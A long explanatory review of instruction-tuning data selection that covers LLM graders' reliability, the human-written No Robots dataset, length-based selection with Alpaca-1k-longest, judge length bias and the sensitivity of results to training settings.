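A model can grade about as consistently as a person when the criteria are clear. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), two computer science students and a language model scored the same 20 tasks from 1 to 5 on four clearly defined criteria. The students' agreement with each other was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the model was 0.89 and 0.88. The sample was very small, however, and ChatGPT graded the Alpaca examples with only the word "accuracy" and a scale to guide it.

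*DKL* (2026) gives a less encouraging figure. Llama 3.1 70B gave question-and-answer pairs about two books a grade from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept only those with a 10. This removed more than a quarter of the pairs but only about 71% of the badly formed ones that people had identified. The other badly formed pairs had received a 10, so a stricter threshold could not have removed them.

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, made the most direct study of errors in grades for training data. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) graded 300,000 examples, including all of Alpaca. No one knew the true grades, so Pang and colleagues assumed that an example and its two most similar neighbours in the dataset deserve the same grade. Disagreement between neighbours then reveals how often the grader errs. With only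 two possible grades, for example, a grader that is wrong 10% of the time would give two equally good neighbours different grades 18% of the time, and the calculation also works in reverse. The full method estimates a table of probabilities,

T(i, j) = P(grade given = j | true grade = i)

which would have 1 in every cell of its diagonal if the grader never erred.

By this estimate, all three models often made errors. GPT-4o-mini was usually off by at most one point, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least reliable. In one pair of neighbours, GPT-4o-mini gave 1 out of 5 to the answer "15% of 100 is 15." and 3 out of 5 to the answer "75" for 15% of 500, though both are correct and the second is terser.

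The assumption about neighbours is weakest for accuracy. "15% of 500 is 75" and "15% of 500 is 85" are almost identical texts, but only the first deserves a good grade. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their prompt asked about rarity, complexity and informativeness, where a single wrong digit matters less. Their error rates therefore can't be applied directly to AlpaGasus, which graded accuracy.

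Other work also finds that automatic scorers disagree. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), five reward models scored the same medical dataset. For each one, training on its 4,000 best-scored examples gave a safer model than training on its 4,000 worst. But the five selected quite different examples, and the trained model's safety depended on which reward model had done the scoring. *T-SHIRT* (2025) raises a more basic problem: research on data selection had hardly examined whether scores stay the same after small changes to an example's text.

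### From better grades to better models

Errors in the grades matter only if they lead to a worse trained model. Pang and colleagues applied AlpaGasus's method to their 300,000 examples, kept 10,000 and trained Llama 3.1 8B. These are the average scores on five benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 300,000 examples | 57.7 |
| 10,000 random examples (mean of three draws) | 57.4 |
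| AlpaGasus's method, grades from Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 |
| AlpaGasus's method, grades from GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 |
| AlpaGasus's method, grades from Mistral 7B | 58.7 |
| AlpaGasus's method, corrected grades from GPT-4o-mini | 59.5 |

Choosing examples by their uncorrected grades raised the score by about one point over choosing at random. When Pang and colleagues replaced suspicious grades with those of similar examples, the score rose by another 1.4 points, but by only 0.2 with Mistral-7B as the base model. GPT-4o-mini graded much more consistently than Llama 3.1 8B, but the examples chosen with each model's grades were equally useful.

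*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for models whose scores guide training. Finer rating scales often improved the trained models without making the judgments consistently more accurate. A coarse scale had limited AlpaGasus because Claude 2 gave only whole-number scores, and Chen and colleagues suggested a wider range of grades for future work.

In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on data filtered by a newer grader, DeepSeek-V3, also generally gave better results than fine-tuning it on random data, though random data caught up at some intermediate dataset sizes. Llama-2-7B-Chat was already an assistant, so the experiment is weaker evidence about turning a base model into one.

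Predicting the value of a whole dataset from its scores is harder. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) took 8 to 14 public datasets for each of six fields, averaged the quality scores within each dataset and checked whether the averages predicted results after fine-tuning. The existing scorers either worked in only a few fields or were inconsistent, with higher scores going with better results in one case and worse results in another. No measure worked well in finance or law. AlpaGasus uses scores differently, to compare examples within one dataset, but these results are a reason not to treat a high average grade as proof of good data.

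Some developers now repair examples that get low grades. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) has GPT-4o-mini grade the examples, corrects the grades with Pang and colleagues' procedure and rewrites the low-scoring examples. Wrong grades do less damage this way, because a good example with a low grade is rewritten unnecessarily but stays in the dataset.

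### Accuracy grades and short answers

The filter may favour easy questions with short answers. All three Alpaca examples that Chen and colleagues print with a grade of 5.0 have responses of one sentence or less. It is easy to answer a question about the capital of France with complete accuracy, but a grader can always find detail missing from a comparison of two kinds of bank. Zhao and colleagues later found that many long examples with low grades train a model well.

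ChatGPT gave its top grades where the question left little to add to the answer, not simply where the answer was short. In Dolly, it gave 5.0 to the answer "George Washington" but only 4.0 to a correct one-line definition of a bicameral legislature, because the definition lacked additional information or examples. It also gave 4.0 to a list of seven Californian crops because California grows many others, although the instruction asked for at least seven.

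If the filter favours such questions, it may discard useful material. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which compared over 120 datasets using more than 600 training runs, reports that response length was the strongest positive sign of a dataset's value, especially in mathematics and science. For code, however, concise responses did better.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, studied the ratio of response length to prompt length. They sorted examples by this ratio, split them into three parts with equal numbers of tokens and trained a model on each, then did the same for three other measures. Training on examples with long responses and short prompts most consistently gave the lowest perplexity on held-out data. The differences between parts were much less clear when examples were sorted by a judge's scores. Both datasets consist of academic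 tasks, many with very short answers, so the finding may partly reflect how little a model learns from responses such as a single multiple-choice letter. Necula and colleagues advise against using the ratio as a universal filter because it could remove short answers that are correct and useful.

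## No Robots: 10,000 examples written by human annotators

AlpaGasus could only select from responses that text-davinci-003 had written. In November 2023, Hugging Face released No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 examples in which people wrote every request and every response. It has 9,500 examples for training and 500 for testing. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes it as "an instruction dataset that wasn't generated by GPTs".

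### Buying the data

Nazneen Rajani, the first of the dataset's six listed authors, described the project that autumn in a Stanford CS25 lecture, *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*. She didn't use the name No Robots, but the dataset she described has the same size and mix of tasks. The work began in January or February 2023, when few instruction datasets were public and most of those were synthetic. Her team wanted an open version of the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, responses that people write to show a model what to do.

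The team commissioned trial batches from three vendors, Surge AI, Scale AI and Amazon. Scale's prompts were very short. Amazon's averaged 54 tokens but reached 1,036. Surge's averaged 104 tokens with a maximum of 500, which was closer to what the team wanted, so the team chose Surge. Rajani did not mention any comparison of the quality of the vendors' responses.

The writers lived in the United States, were between 19 and 62 years old, and had qualifications ranging from technical degrees to doctorates. The team asked for Americans to copy OpenAI, although OpenAI's survey of its labellers found that most came from the US or Southeast Asia.

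Rajani said the 10,000 demonstrations, together with 20,000 dialogues in which people rated a model's answers, cost about half a million dollars. She did not say how much went to each. If a demonstration cost as much as a dialogue, each cost about $17. A demonstration could have cost at most $50, compared with about one cent for an Alpaca example.

### A task mix taken from OpenAI's users

Hugging Face told the vendor how many examples of each kind it wanted. The last column shows how OpenAI's contractors had sorted requests that users sent to its models:

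| Category | Typical task | No Robots | OpenAI's users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | write a story or an advertisement | 4,560 (45.6%) | 45.6% |
| Open QA | answer a question from general knowledge | 1,240 (12.4%) | 12.4% |
| Brainstorm | suggest ideas | 1,120 (11.2%) | 11.2% |
| Chat | hold a conversation, often in character | 850 (8.5%) | 8.4% |
| Rewrite | translate or change the tone of a text | 660 (6.6%) | 6.6% |
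| Summarize | shorten a supplied text | 420 (4.2%) | 4.2% |
| Coding | debug or explain code | 350 (3.5%) | – |
| Classify | label the sentiment of a tweet | 350 (3.5%) | 3.5% |
| Closed QA | answer a question about a supplied text | 260 (2.6%) | 2.6% |
| Extract | list the place names in an article | 190 (1.9%) | 1.9% |
| Other | – | – | 3.5% |

No Robots copies OpenAI's category percentages almost exactly. Rajani's team didn't know what OpenAI's "other" category contained, so it gave that 3.5% to coding. Chat's share is 0.1 percentage points higher, presumably because OpenAI's rounded figures add up to 99.9% and the team needed ten more examples to reach 10,000.

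However, these percentages describe requests from real users, which OpenAI used mainly in later stages of training. They do not describe the demonstrations InstructGPT learned from, because OpenAI's labellers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for that stage.

Labellers often wrote an instruction, such as giving the sentiment of a tweet, along with several tweets and their answers. OpenAI turned K such pairs into K training examples, each with the other K − 1 pairs in its prompt. There were therefore fewer than 12,725 separate tasks, and the responses to labeller-written prompts were short, at 38 tokens on average. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) reports an average of 212 tokens for responses in No Robots. No Robots is also closer than OpenAI's dataset to what people ask an assistant.

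### A chatbot that stutters

The only example on the dataset card starts with a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer gives an assistant before the user writes anything. It describes Bunny, a timid chatbot that stutters and doubts its own answers. The user then asks about the Library of Alexandria, the founder of Coca-Cola and an album by the rapper Loyle Carner. The annotator, writing as Bunny, answered the Coca-Cola question with "D-don't quote me on this, but I- it might be John Pemberton."

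An example like this can supply three training targets, one for each answer, with everything before the answer as its context. In the third answer, the model still has to stutter, even though the stutter is mentioned only in the system prompt. LIMA needed only 30 added dialogues to improve at conversation. No Robots has 850 chat examples, though most of the dataset is single exchanges.

The idea for Bunny may have come from OpenAI, whose published sample prompts include Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and sarcastically. But OpenAI's chat prompts were among its longest, averaging 386 tokens, while those in No Robots are among the dataset's shortest. Rajani found this surprising and said the team gave it little thought until it had trained models and seen the results.

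### Missing documentation and a vendor's licence

The dataset card has only the placeholder "More Information Needed" in its fields for the reasons behind the dataset, the annotation process, the annotators and any known biases. Rajani's lecture fills some of the gaps, but it doesn't cover the instructions the annotators received or how their work was checked. A user, davodavo, asked for these details in *Additional information detailing the creation of the dataset*, wanting to repeat the procedure for a language with little training data. OpenAI had disclosed more about how it screened its labellers, including a test in which they wrote responses to sensitive requests and researchers rated the results.

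The dataset's makers said in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *non-commercial license*, that they had told the vendor they wanted no outputs from language models, but there is no published check that the vendor complied. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the dataset, later wrote in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* that buyers find it increasingly hard to be sure the data they buy contains no model-written text. He was writing about the market in general, and there is no sign that the No Robots annotators broke the rule. One user in the thread complained of "numerous errors" but didn't list them, and nobody seems to have published an error rate like the one Huawei's experts produced for Alpaca.

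No Robots has the same non-commercial licence as Alpaca, CC BY-NC 4.0. The vendor would let Hugging Face publish the data only under a non-commercial licence, even though human-written data should avoid OpenAI's restrictions on model outputs. Contracts with data vendors often forbid open release by default, according to Interconnects. The vendor also asked Hugging Face not to name it, although Rajani had already named Surge in her lecture. The makers said in the thread that they would have preferred a permissive licence, but hoped the dataset would still help researchers compare synthetic and human-written data.

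### Are the judges to blame for low scores?

Hugging Face recommends MT-Bench and AlpacaEval for testing models trained on No Robots, but warns that both rely on judges like GPT-4, which give higher scores to models distilled from GPT models. Models trained on No Robots may therefore score lower than those trained on synthetic datasets, so the company suggests adding human votes from Chatbot Arena. Rajani gave the same warning in her lecture. She thought the human-written answers were more factual and of higher quality, but they could be very succinct, and GPT-4 gives higher scores to long answers.

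Li and colleagues later showed that the bias exists for some pairs of teacher and judge. It can't be the whole explanation, because No Robots also did worse than other human-written data. Rajani's team fine-tuned Llama 2 13B separately on No Robots, on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and on 500 of the longest examples from Open Assistant, a dataset written by volunteers. The No Robots model did slightly better on three benchmarks with fixed answers (ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag) and worse on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. On MT-Bench, it did worse than both of the other models.

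The likely explanation for the low MT-Bench score seemed to be length, since LIMA's and Open Assistant's examples were much longer. The team tested this by holding the number of examples fixed and varying their length. Longer examples helped on TruthfulQA, but GPT-4 slightly preferred the model trained on shorter ones, so the low score remained unexplained.

The team also trained on growing portions of the data, starting with 10%. Benchmark scores levelled off quickly. MT-Bench scores barely rose after about 4,000 examples, so by these measures more than half of the demonstrations Hugging Face bought added little.

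*Reformatted Alignment* compares No Robots with two other datasets on two base models. GPT-3.5 judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4 judged MT-Bench:

| Base model | Training data | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 46.1% | 4.86 |
| | No Robots | 44.3% | 5.48 |
| | No Robots, partly reformatted | 48.1% | 5.62 |
| | Open-Platypus | 55.7% | 5.94 |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 51.2% | 5.66 |
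| | No Robots | 44.2% | 5.44 |
| | No Robots, partly reformatted | 48.3% | 5.46 |
| | Open-Platypus | 59.6% | 6.58 |

No Robots scored lower than Alpaca in three of the four comparisons, even though its responses are three times as long and judges usually favour longer responses. That fits Hugging Face's warning. But Open-Platypus, a collection of 25,000 mostly scientific and logical questions, scored highest in all four, and people wrote about 90% of it. Its responses are about as long as No Robots' (225 tokens against 212). GPT judges evidently don't give a model a lower score just because people wrote its training data. The datasets also differ in size and subject, so the table can't show how human authorship affects the scores.

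The dialogues did not consistently help either. On MT-Bench's follow-up questions, Llama 2 scored higher when fine-tuned on No Robots than on Alpaca (5.15 to 4.16), but Mistral scored lower (4.94 to 5.26).

### Human-written against model-written text

Peng and colleagues kept Alpaca's instructions and replaced the responses. A similar experiment on No Robots would use a strong model to answer the 9,500 training prompts, then train one copy of a base model on those answers and another on the annotators' answers. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

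For the reformatted rows in the table, a language model rewrote responses to match a layout designed for each kind of task, such as an analysis followed by numbered steps for a mathematics puzzle. It left stories and poems alone, and for some factual tasks it also received search results. The procedure substantially changed only 15.9% of the responses, and the average length stayed at 212 tokens. The AlpacaEval win rate still rose by about four points with both base models, while the MT-Bench score barely changed.

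Better layout or the facts from the search results might explain that rise, but longer training responses can't. The judge, GPT-3.5, may also have scored the responses higher because their style came from a related model, since the paper gives ChatGPT as its example of a rewriter. People who compared answers to a separate set of questions also found the reformatted version more readable, but they called more ties than GPT-4 did, which suggests layout mattered less to them.

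Shortly before No Robots came out, Rajani's team had success with Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B trained on synthetic conversations and on GPT-4's rankings of answers. Zephyr beat ChatGPT on AlpacaEval, and Rajani estimated that the training run cost less than $50. Zephyr used a different base model from her No Robots experiments and had an extra stage of training on preferences, so its success is weak evidence about who should write the responses.

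There is better evidence about who should write the requests. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compares requests that people typed into a public chatbot site with requests from Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model invents them. In two of the comparisons, the same model answered both kinds of request and the number of examples was equal:

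| Examples in each set | Model-written requests, MT-Bench | Human-written requests, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

The human-written requests did clearly better both times. If this carries over to No Robots, its prompts may be more useful than its responses. It may not carry over, because the No Robots annotators were filling quotas for pay, while the visitors to the chatbot site presumably wanted answers.

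### From main course to ingredient

Developers have since moved further away from human-written responses. In a January 2026 version of his online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that "synthetic generation has largely won" for instruction data, because strong models write better responses than most people can provide at scale. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

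No Robots is still used as a small part of larger mixtures. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's open recipe for turning base models into assistants, includes all 9,500 training prompts for diversity. They make up 1% of the 939,344 prompts in its supervised fine-tuning, too small a share to determine their effect from the finished model's scores. The recipe uses the same prompts again in preference tuning, a later stage that trains the model to favour the better of two answers, but replaces the annotators' answers with ones written by language models.

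Other researchers have used No Robots through Tulu 3. For *BLEUBERI* (2025), a study of reward signals for instruction following, researchers drew 50,000 examples from five of Tulu 3's sources and tried to balance the sources. They dropped any example whose instruction or response had fewer than 10 or more than 512 tokens. No Robots contributed 7,403 examples, well below the 13,706 from each of the three largest sources, so the length limits probably excluded about a fifth of it. *Puro-2B* (August 2026), a report on a small model trained on consumer graphics cards, still lists No Robots among the seven general sources that supply 45% of the response tokens in one of its fine-tuning experiments.

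## Alpaca-1k-longest: choosing examples by response length alone

Selecting good responses for LIMA and AlpaGasus took some effort. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland tried a rule that needs no people and no grader. They sorted Alpaca's 52,000 examples by response length and kept the longest 1,000. They proposed the resulting dataset, Alpaca-1k-longest, as a baseline that any more elaborate selection method should have to beat.

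The idea of selecting by length came partly from LIMA, whose responses are much longer than Alpaca's. Zhao and colleagues argued that a long response contains more to learn from and is harder to memorise. They found that training loss fell more slowly on the longest 1,000 examples than on the shortest 1,000 or a random 1,000. The method does not check whether a response is correct.

### Results on three base models

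Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on Alpaca-1k-longest, LIMA, all of Alpaca, and the 1,000 Alpaca examples that AlpaGasus's grader had scored highest. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts and the 730 prompts that Chen and colleagues had used for AlpaGasus, 1,030 in total.

The model trained on Alpaca-1k-longest won 46.3% of its comparisons against LIMA, the strongest of the three rivals, and lost 28.3%, which is a win rate of 62% excluding ties. It did so even though its training set took no manual work and was drawn from a dataset that LIMA had beaten easily.

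AlpaGasus was at a disadvantage in this test because its full set is about nine times as large as the one used here. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the full set with the 9,000 longest Alpaca examples. The longest examples gave better results on all five sets of prompts, so choosing by length worked better than choosing by grade at both sizes.

The model trained on the longest examples also beat one trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, winning 72.1% of comparisons and losing 9.9% with Google's PaLM-2 as the judge. The two sets have the same number of examples, but the longest responses have several times as many words as the average one, so the model trained on them had far more text to learn from.

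Necula and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal across groups of examples and still found an advantage for long responses to short prompts. They regard this as support for Zhao and colleagues. The total length of prompt and response was a poor substitute for the ratio of response length to prompt length. In one of their two datasets, 85.5% of the examples with the highest ratios were in the group with the shortest total length.

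Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other base models. The AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates are without the length correction:

| Test | Base model | Alpaca, all 52,000 | AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | LIMA | Alpaca-1k-longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-2-7B | 2.74% | 2.69% | 2.74% | 3.16% |
| | Llama-2-13B | 3.90% | 4.87% | 5.64% | 4.80% |
| | Mistral-7B | 3.42% | 4.91% | 6.76% | 7.13% |
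| MT-Bench | Llama-2-7B | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| | Llama-2-13B | 5.40 | 4.70 | 5.18 | 5.32 |
| | Mistral-7B | 5.35 | 6.06 | 6.18 | 5.80 |

Alpaca-1k-longest comes first in three of the six rows, but its leads there are tiny. On AlpacaEval, the difference between 3.16% and 2.74% amounts to three to four prompts, which could easily be chance. Rewording the prompt can have almost as large an effect. When Dubois and colleagues asked the original Alpaca 7B to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose from 2.6% to 2.9%.

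With Llama-2-13B as the base model, LIMA scored highest on AlpacaEval, and both GPT-4 and PaLM-2 rated it above Alpaca-1k-longest in direct comparison. With the same base model, the full Alpaca dataset scored higher on MT-Bench than any of the three small sets. With Mistral-7B, Alpaca-1k-longest scored below both LIMA and the AlpaGasus examples on MT-Bench, although Zhao and colleagues describe their improvements on that benchmark as consistent.

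These results suggest that Alpaca-1k-longest is about as good as LIMA, which is surprising given how little work went into choosing its examples.

### Why most of the examples have low grades

ChatGPT, which AlpaGasus used to grade Alpaca's examples, gave most of the 1,000 longest a score of 3.5. AlpaGasus kept only examples that scored at least 4.5, so the two sets hardly overlap. About three quarters of Alpaca scored 4.0 or more, which puts most of the longest examples in the bottom quarter of the dataset by score. Even so, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest examples to one trained on AlpaGasus's highest-scoring examples.

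Zhao and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT favors long responses when it compares two models, but relies on other features when it grades a training example. It graded the examples only on accuracy, but compared the models on helpfulness and detail as well. An essay with one wrong statement may deserve a lower accuracy grade than a correct two-word answer, but a model can learn much more from the essay about how to answer an open request. The low grades may therefore be fair even if the examples are useful.

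The less flattering explanation is that the grader scored the data accurately and the judges overrated the models trained on long responses. If judges favor length and overlook mistakes, such training will raise a model's scores without making it a better assistant.

### Do judges simply prefer long answers?

On AlpacaEval, the Llama-2-7B model trained on Alpaca-1k-longest wrote 1,810 characters per answer on average, compared with 586 for the model trained on all of Alpaca and 745 for the one trained on the AlpaGasus examples. AlpacaEval's uncorrected score strongly rewards detail, so length could account for much of the difference in scores.

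Length is a weaker explanation for the results against LIMA. LIMA's training responses are more than twice as long as those in Alpaca-1k-longest, and the two Llama-2-7B models gave answers of similar length to the 1,030 prompts. On AlpacaEval, the model with longer answers didn't always have the higher win rate. Alpaca-1k-longest had a higher win rate than LIMA with Llama-2-7B, where its answers were a third longer (1,810 characters to 1,360), and with Mistral-7B, where they were shorter (937 to 1,197). It had a lower win rate with Llama-2-13B, where the lengths were almost equal.

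One published example shows that the extra text can be useful. Asked to plan a five-day trip through Switzerland from Basel, the Llama-2-7B model trained on Alpaca-1k-longest gave a sensible route with something to do each day, though it recommended a cheese that does not exist. The route from the model trained on all of Alpaca visited the same cities twice. The LIMA model kept repeating the same restaurants and bars and ran out of space before the fifth day.

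Zhao and colleagues ran several checks for length bias. In the first, they prevented the models trained on Alpaca and AlpaGasus from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made their answers about as long as those of the model trained on Alpaca-1k-longest. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still clearly preferred the Alpaca-1k-longest model's answers. This isn't a very fair test, because a model that has finished its answer and has to keep writing will probably add filler.

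A better version of the test used instructions to control the length of Mistral-7B models' responses. Zhao and colleagues asked the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models for a set number of paragraphs and asked the Alpaca-1k-longest model to "answer in as few words as possible". The Alpaca-1k-longest model's responses averaged 184 tokens against Alpaca's 197, and 158 against AlpaGasus's 143, and it won both comparisons. No such instruction worked with Llama-2-7B, so this evidence comes from one base model.

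They also doubled the maximum length of an answer on AlpacaEval. For their best Llama-2-7B model, the average length rose from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, while the win rate fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. They conclude that length alone has no significant influence on the score. But a higher limit mainly changes answers that the old limit cut off, and many of those were probably already repetitive. The test shows that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, doesn't give endless text a higher score, but it doesn't show whether a fuller answer scores better than a short one.

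PaLM-2 generally agreed with GPT-4, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of OpenAI's models. Both judges could still share a bias toward longer responses.

The most convincing evidence comes from human raters, who compared answers to 100 of the prompts from two Llama-2-7B models, one trained on Alpaca-1k-longest and the other on all of Alpaca. They were told to ignore length and an engaging tone. Of 425 preferences, 71.0% favoured Alpaca-1k-longest. Several votes concerned the same pair of answers, so the effective sample is smaller than 425, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be chance. The raters may not have been able to ignore length, however. In one sample question, about a slide introducing Cantonese, one answer was a paragraph of facts about the language and the other was two sentences about the layout. A reader who prefers the first may be responding to its length,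 its content or both.

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't need a judge. Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores on four of them (ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande). Untuned Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1%. Training it on either Alpaca-1k-longest or the AlpaGasus examples added about one point, while training it on LIMA raised the average to 55.9%. Zhao and colleagues left out a fifth benchmark, HellaSwag, because some of its questions come from wikiHow articles that are also in LIMA.

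The checks are good evidence that Alpaca-1k-longest trains a better assistant than the full Alpaca dataset. They are much weaker evidence about how it compares with LIMA, because neither the equal-length comparisons nor the human study included LIMA. The benchmarks did include it, and it scored higher than Alpaca-1k-longest.

### Later tests of the length rule

Other researchers have since tested the rule with different data and measures. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that examples with long responses worked better than full datasets or examples selected for quality and diversity. Shen argues that detailed responses are usually more helpful, so choosing long ones is a crude way of choosing those that resemble good human conversation.

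*T-SHIRT* reports a test with newer base models and evaluations that correct for length or style. Its researchers took the longest 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, about 2,600 examples, and compared them with a random 5% and with the full dataset:

| Base model | Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | all of Alpaca-GPT4 | 9.10 | 5.20 | 32.75 |
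| | random 5% | 8.13 | 5.50 | 30.71 |
| | longest 5% | 11.91 | 6.80 | 51.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | all of Alpaca-GPT4 | 8.81 | 11.50 | 77.10 |
| | random 5% | 16.45 | 14.70 | 33.13 |
| | longest 5% | 19.15 | 14.30 | 84.61 |

The longest examples beat the random ones in five of the six comparisons and the full dataset in all six. They also had the highest length-controlled score of every method tested, including the one that *T-SHIRT* proposes. The mathematics results don't depend on a judge, but the random set's 33.13 with Qwen2.5 is suspiciously low. The same model solves 77% of the problems after another kind of light fine-tuning, so it probably hasn't lost the ability, and the low score may be due to the form of its answers. Long responses may have taught the models to write out their working.

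A study from Meta, *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), found less favourable results. It fine-tuned Llama-2-13B and tested it on IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions such as mentioning a keyword three times. The model trained on all of Alpaca fully complied with 36.2% of the prompts, compared with 19.4% for the model trained on the 1,000 longest examples and 22.0% for the one trained on the 5,000 longest. The other methods of choosing 1,000 examples scored between 18.3% and 26.8%, so the loss seems to come mainly from using so few examples rather than from choosing long ones.

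Yang and colleagues also applied the rule to a more complex set of 70,000 examples, keeping the 5,000 longest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the resulting model had a win rate of 5.86%, compared with 4.91% for a method that adds an example only if it differs enough from those already chosen. After the length correction, the longest examples scored 7.04% and the other method 9.55%, so the judge's preference for long answers accounts for the whole lead in this comparison.

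They also offer an explanation for the rule's successes. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, to count how many features each Alpaca text activates. The count had a correlation of 0.92 with the length of the text, which they take as support for the idea that longer responses contain more to learn. But a longer text has more opportunities to activate features, whatever its quality, so some correlation is almost inevitable.

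Judges can have good reason to prefer longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's "desirability" from its "information mass", roughly how much information it contains. Judges gave higher win rates to answers with more information, as long as the answers weren't undesirable in other ways. Soumik also tested judges on pairs where the shorter answer was the longer one cut off partway, and they chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so without rewarding padding, which makes them better suited to a comparison like this than the judges Zhao and colleagues had.

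### Rewriting the 1,000 responses

Long responses aren't necessarily well organised, so Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite all 1,000. In the prompt, they first asked the model to explain why the existing answer was not good, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure. They then asked for a better answer with the same content, and suggested changing the level of detail or adding bullet points.

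| Base model | AlpacaEval 2.0, original → rewritten | Average answer length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.16% → 6.00% | 1,810 → 1,732 | 3.96 → 4.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.80% → 8.44% | 1,104 → 1,646 | 5.32 → 6.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.13% → 11.74% | 937 → 1,170 | 5.80 → 6.00 |

With Llama-2-7B, the win rate almost doubled while the answers became slightly shorter, so length can't explain that gain. It may explain part of the gain with the other two base models, whose answers grew by 49% and 25%. Across the three base models, models trained on the rewritten set won 59.9% of direct comparisons with models trained on LIMA and lost 20.2%. Training on the rewritten set also gave a score of 56.4% on the four benchmarks, just above LIMA's 55.9%.

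Besides changing the layout, the rewriting replaced the teacher, text-davinci-003, with a stronger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as Peng and colleagues had done with GPT-4. The prompt also encouraged bullet points, which judges are known to favour. The comparison with LIMA would have been fairer if LIMA's responses had been rewritten in the same way.

An earlier method called reflection-tuning had used a language model to improve all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples. Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 5.93% after training on that full set and 6.00% after training on the 1,000 rewritten long examples, so the other 51,000 did not improve its win rate.

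Zhao and colleagues then added NEFTune, which mixes random noise into the model's numerical representation of the input during training. It raised Llama-2-7B's win rate further, to 7.88%, but added at most about 0.3 points with the other two base models. For comparison, Meta's assistant version of Llama-2-7B, which was trained on 27,000 examples and about 3 million human preferences, had a win rate of 4.96%.

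### Sixteen training settings, two different winners

Moon and colleagues tested whether the ranking of LIMA and Alpaca-1k-longest depends on the training settings. They chose two common values each for the learning rate, the learning-rate schedule (how the rate changes during training), the batch size and the number of epochs, giving 16 combinations. For each combination, they trained Llama-2-7B once on each dataset and had GPT-4o compare the two models on three sets of prompts.

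Alpaca-1k-longest was better on all three sets of prompts under five of the settings, and LIMA was better on all three under two others. A researcher who tried only one of these settings could therefore have reported either dataset as better. The winner also varied by setting when the experiment was repeated with Mistral-7B, so testing a second base model does not solve the problem.

The two training settings that favoured LIMA worked poorly for both datasets. Moon and colleagues compared each setting with a reference setting on the 180 Koala prompts. With Alpaca-1k-longest, the models trained with those two settings won 35 and 30 comparisons and lost 136 and 145. With LIMA, they won 51 and 61 and lost 121 and 109. LIMA came out ahead because these settings harmed its models less. Three of the five settings that favoured Alpaca-1k-longest were also poor, but the other two did nearly as well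 as the reference.

The number of epochs made a large difference. Seven of the ten earlier studies that Moon and colleagues list for Llama-2-7B and 1,000 examples had trained for three epochs, but 15 gave much better models. The difference in the number of updates shows why three may be too few:

| Training run | Examples × epochs | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, a common setting | 3,000 | 128 | 23 |
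| 1,000 examples, best setting in Moon and colleagues' test | 15,000 | 256 | 59 |
| 1,000 examples, as trained by Zhao and colleagues | 15,000 | 128 | 117 |
| LIMA's own recipe for the 65B model | 15,000 | 32 | 469 |
| All of Alpaca | 156,000 | 128 | 1,219 |

Training for three epochs on all of Alpaca gives a model about 50 times as many updates as training for three epochs on 1,000 selected examples. If the model trained on the small set does worse, that may be because it has barely begun to change. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training on their small sets for 15 epochs. But their batch size was twice the 64 that Zhou and colleagues used for smaller models, so LIMA got half the updates it would have had under Zhou and colleagues' recipe.

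The best setting had only 59 updates, so more updates are not always better. Its learning rate was 0.00002, twice what Zhao and colleagues had used for Llama-2-7B, so each update made a larger change. In a more recent study, O'Neill and colleagues tried a range of learning rates on models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found the best results at a similar value, near 0.00003, when they trained all of a model's parameters.

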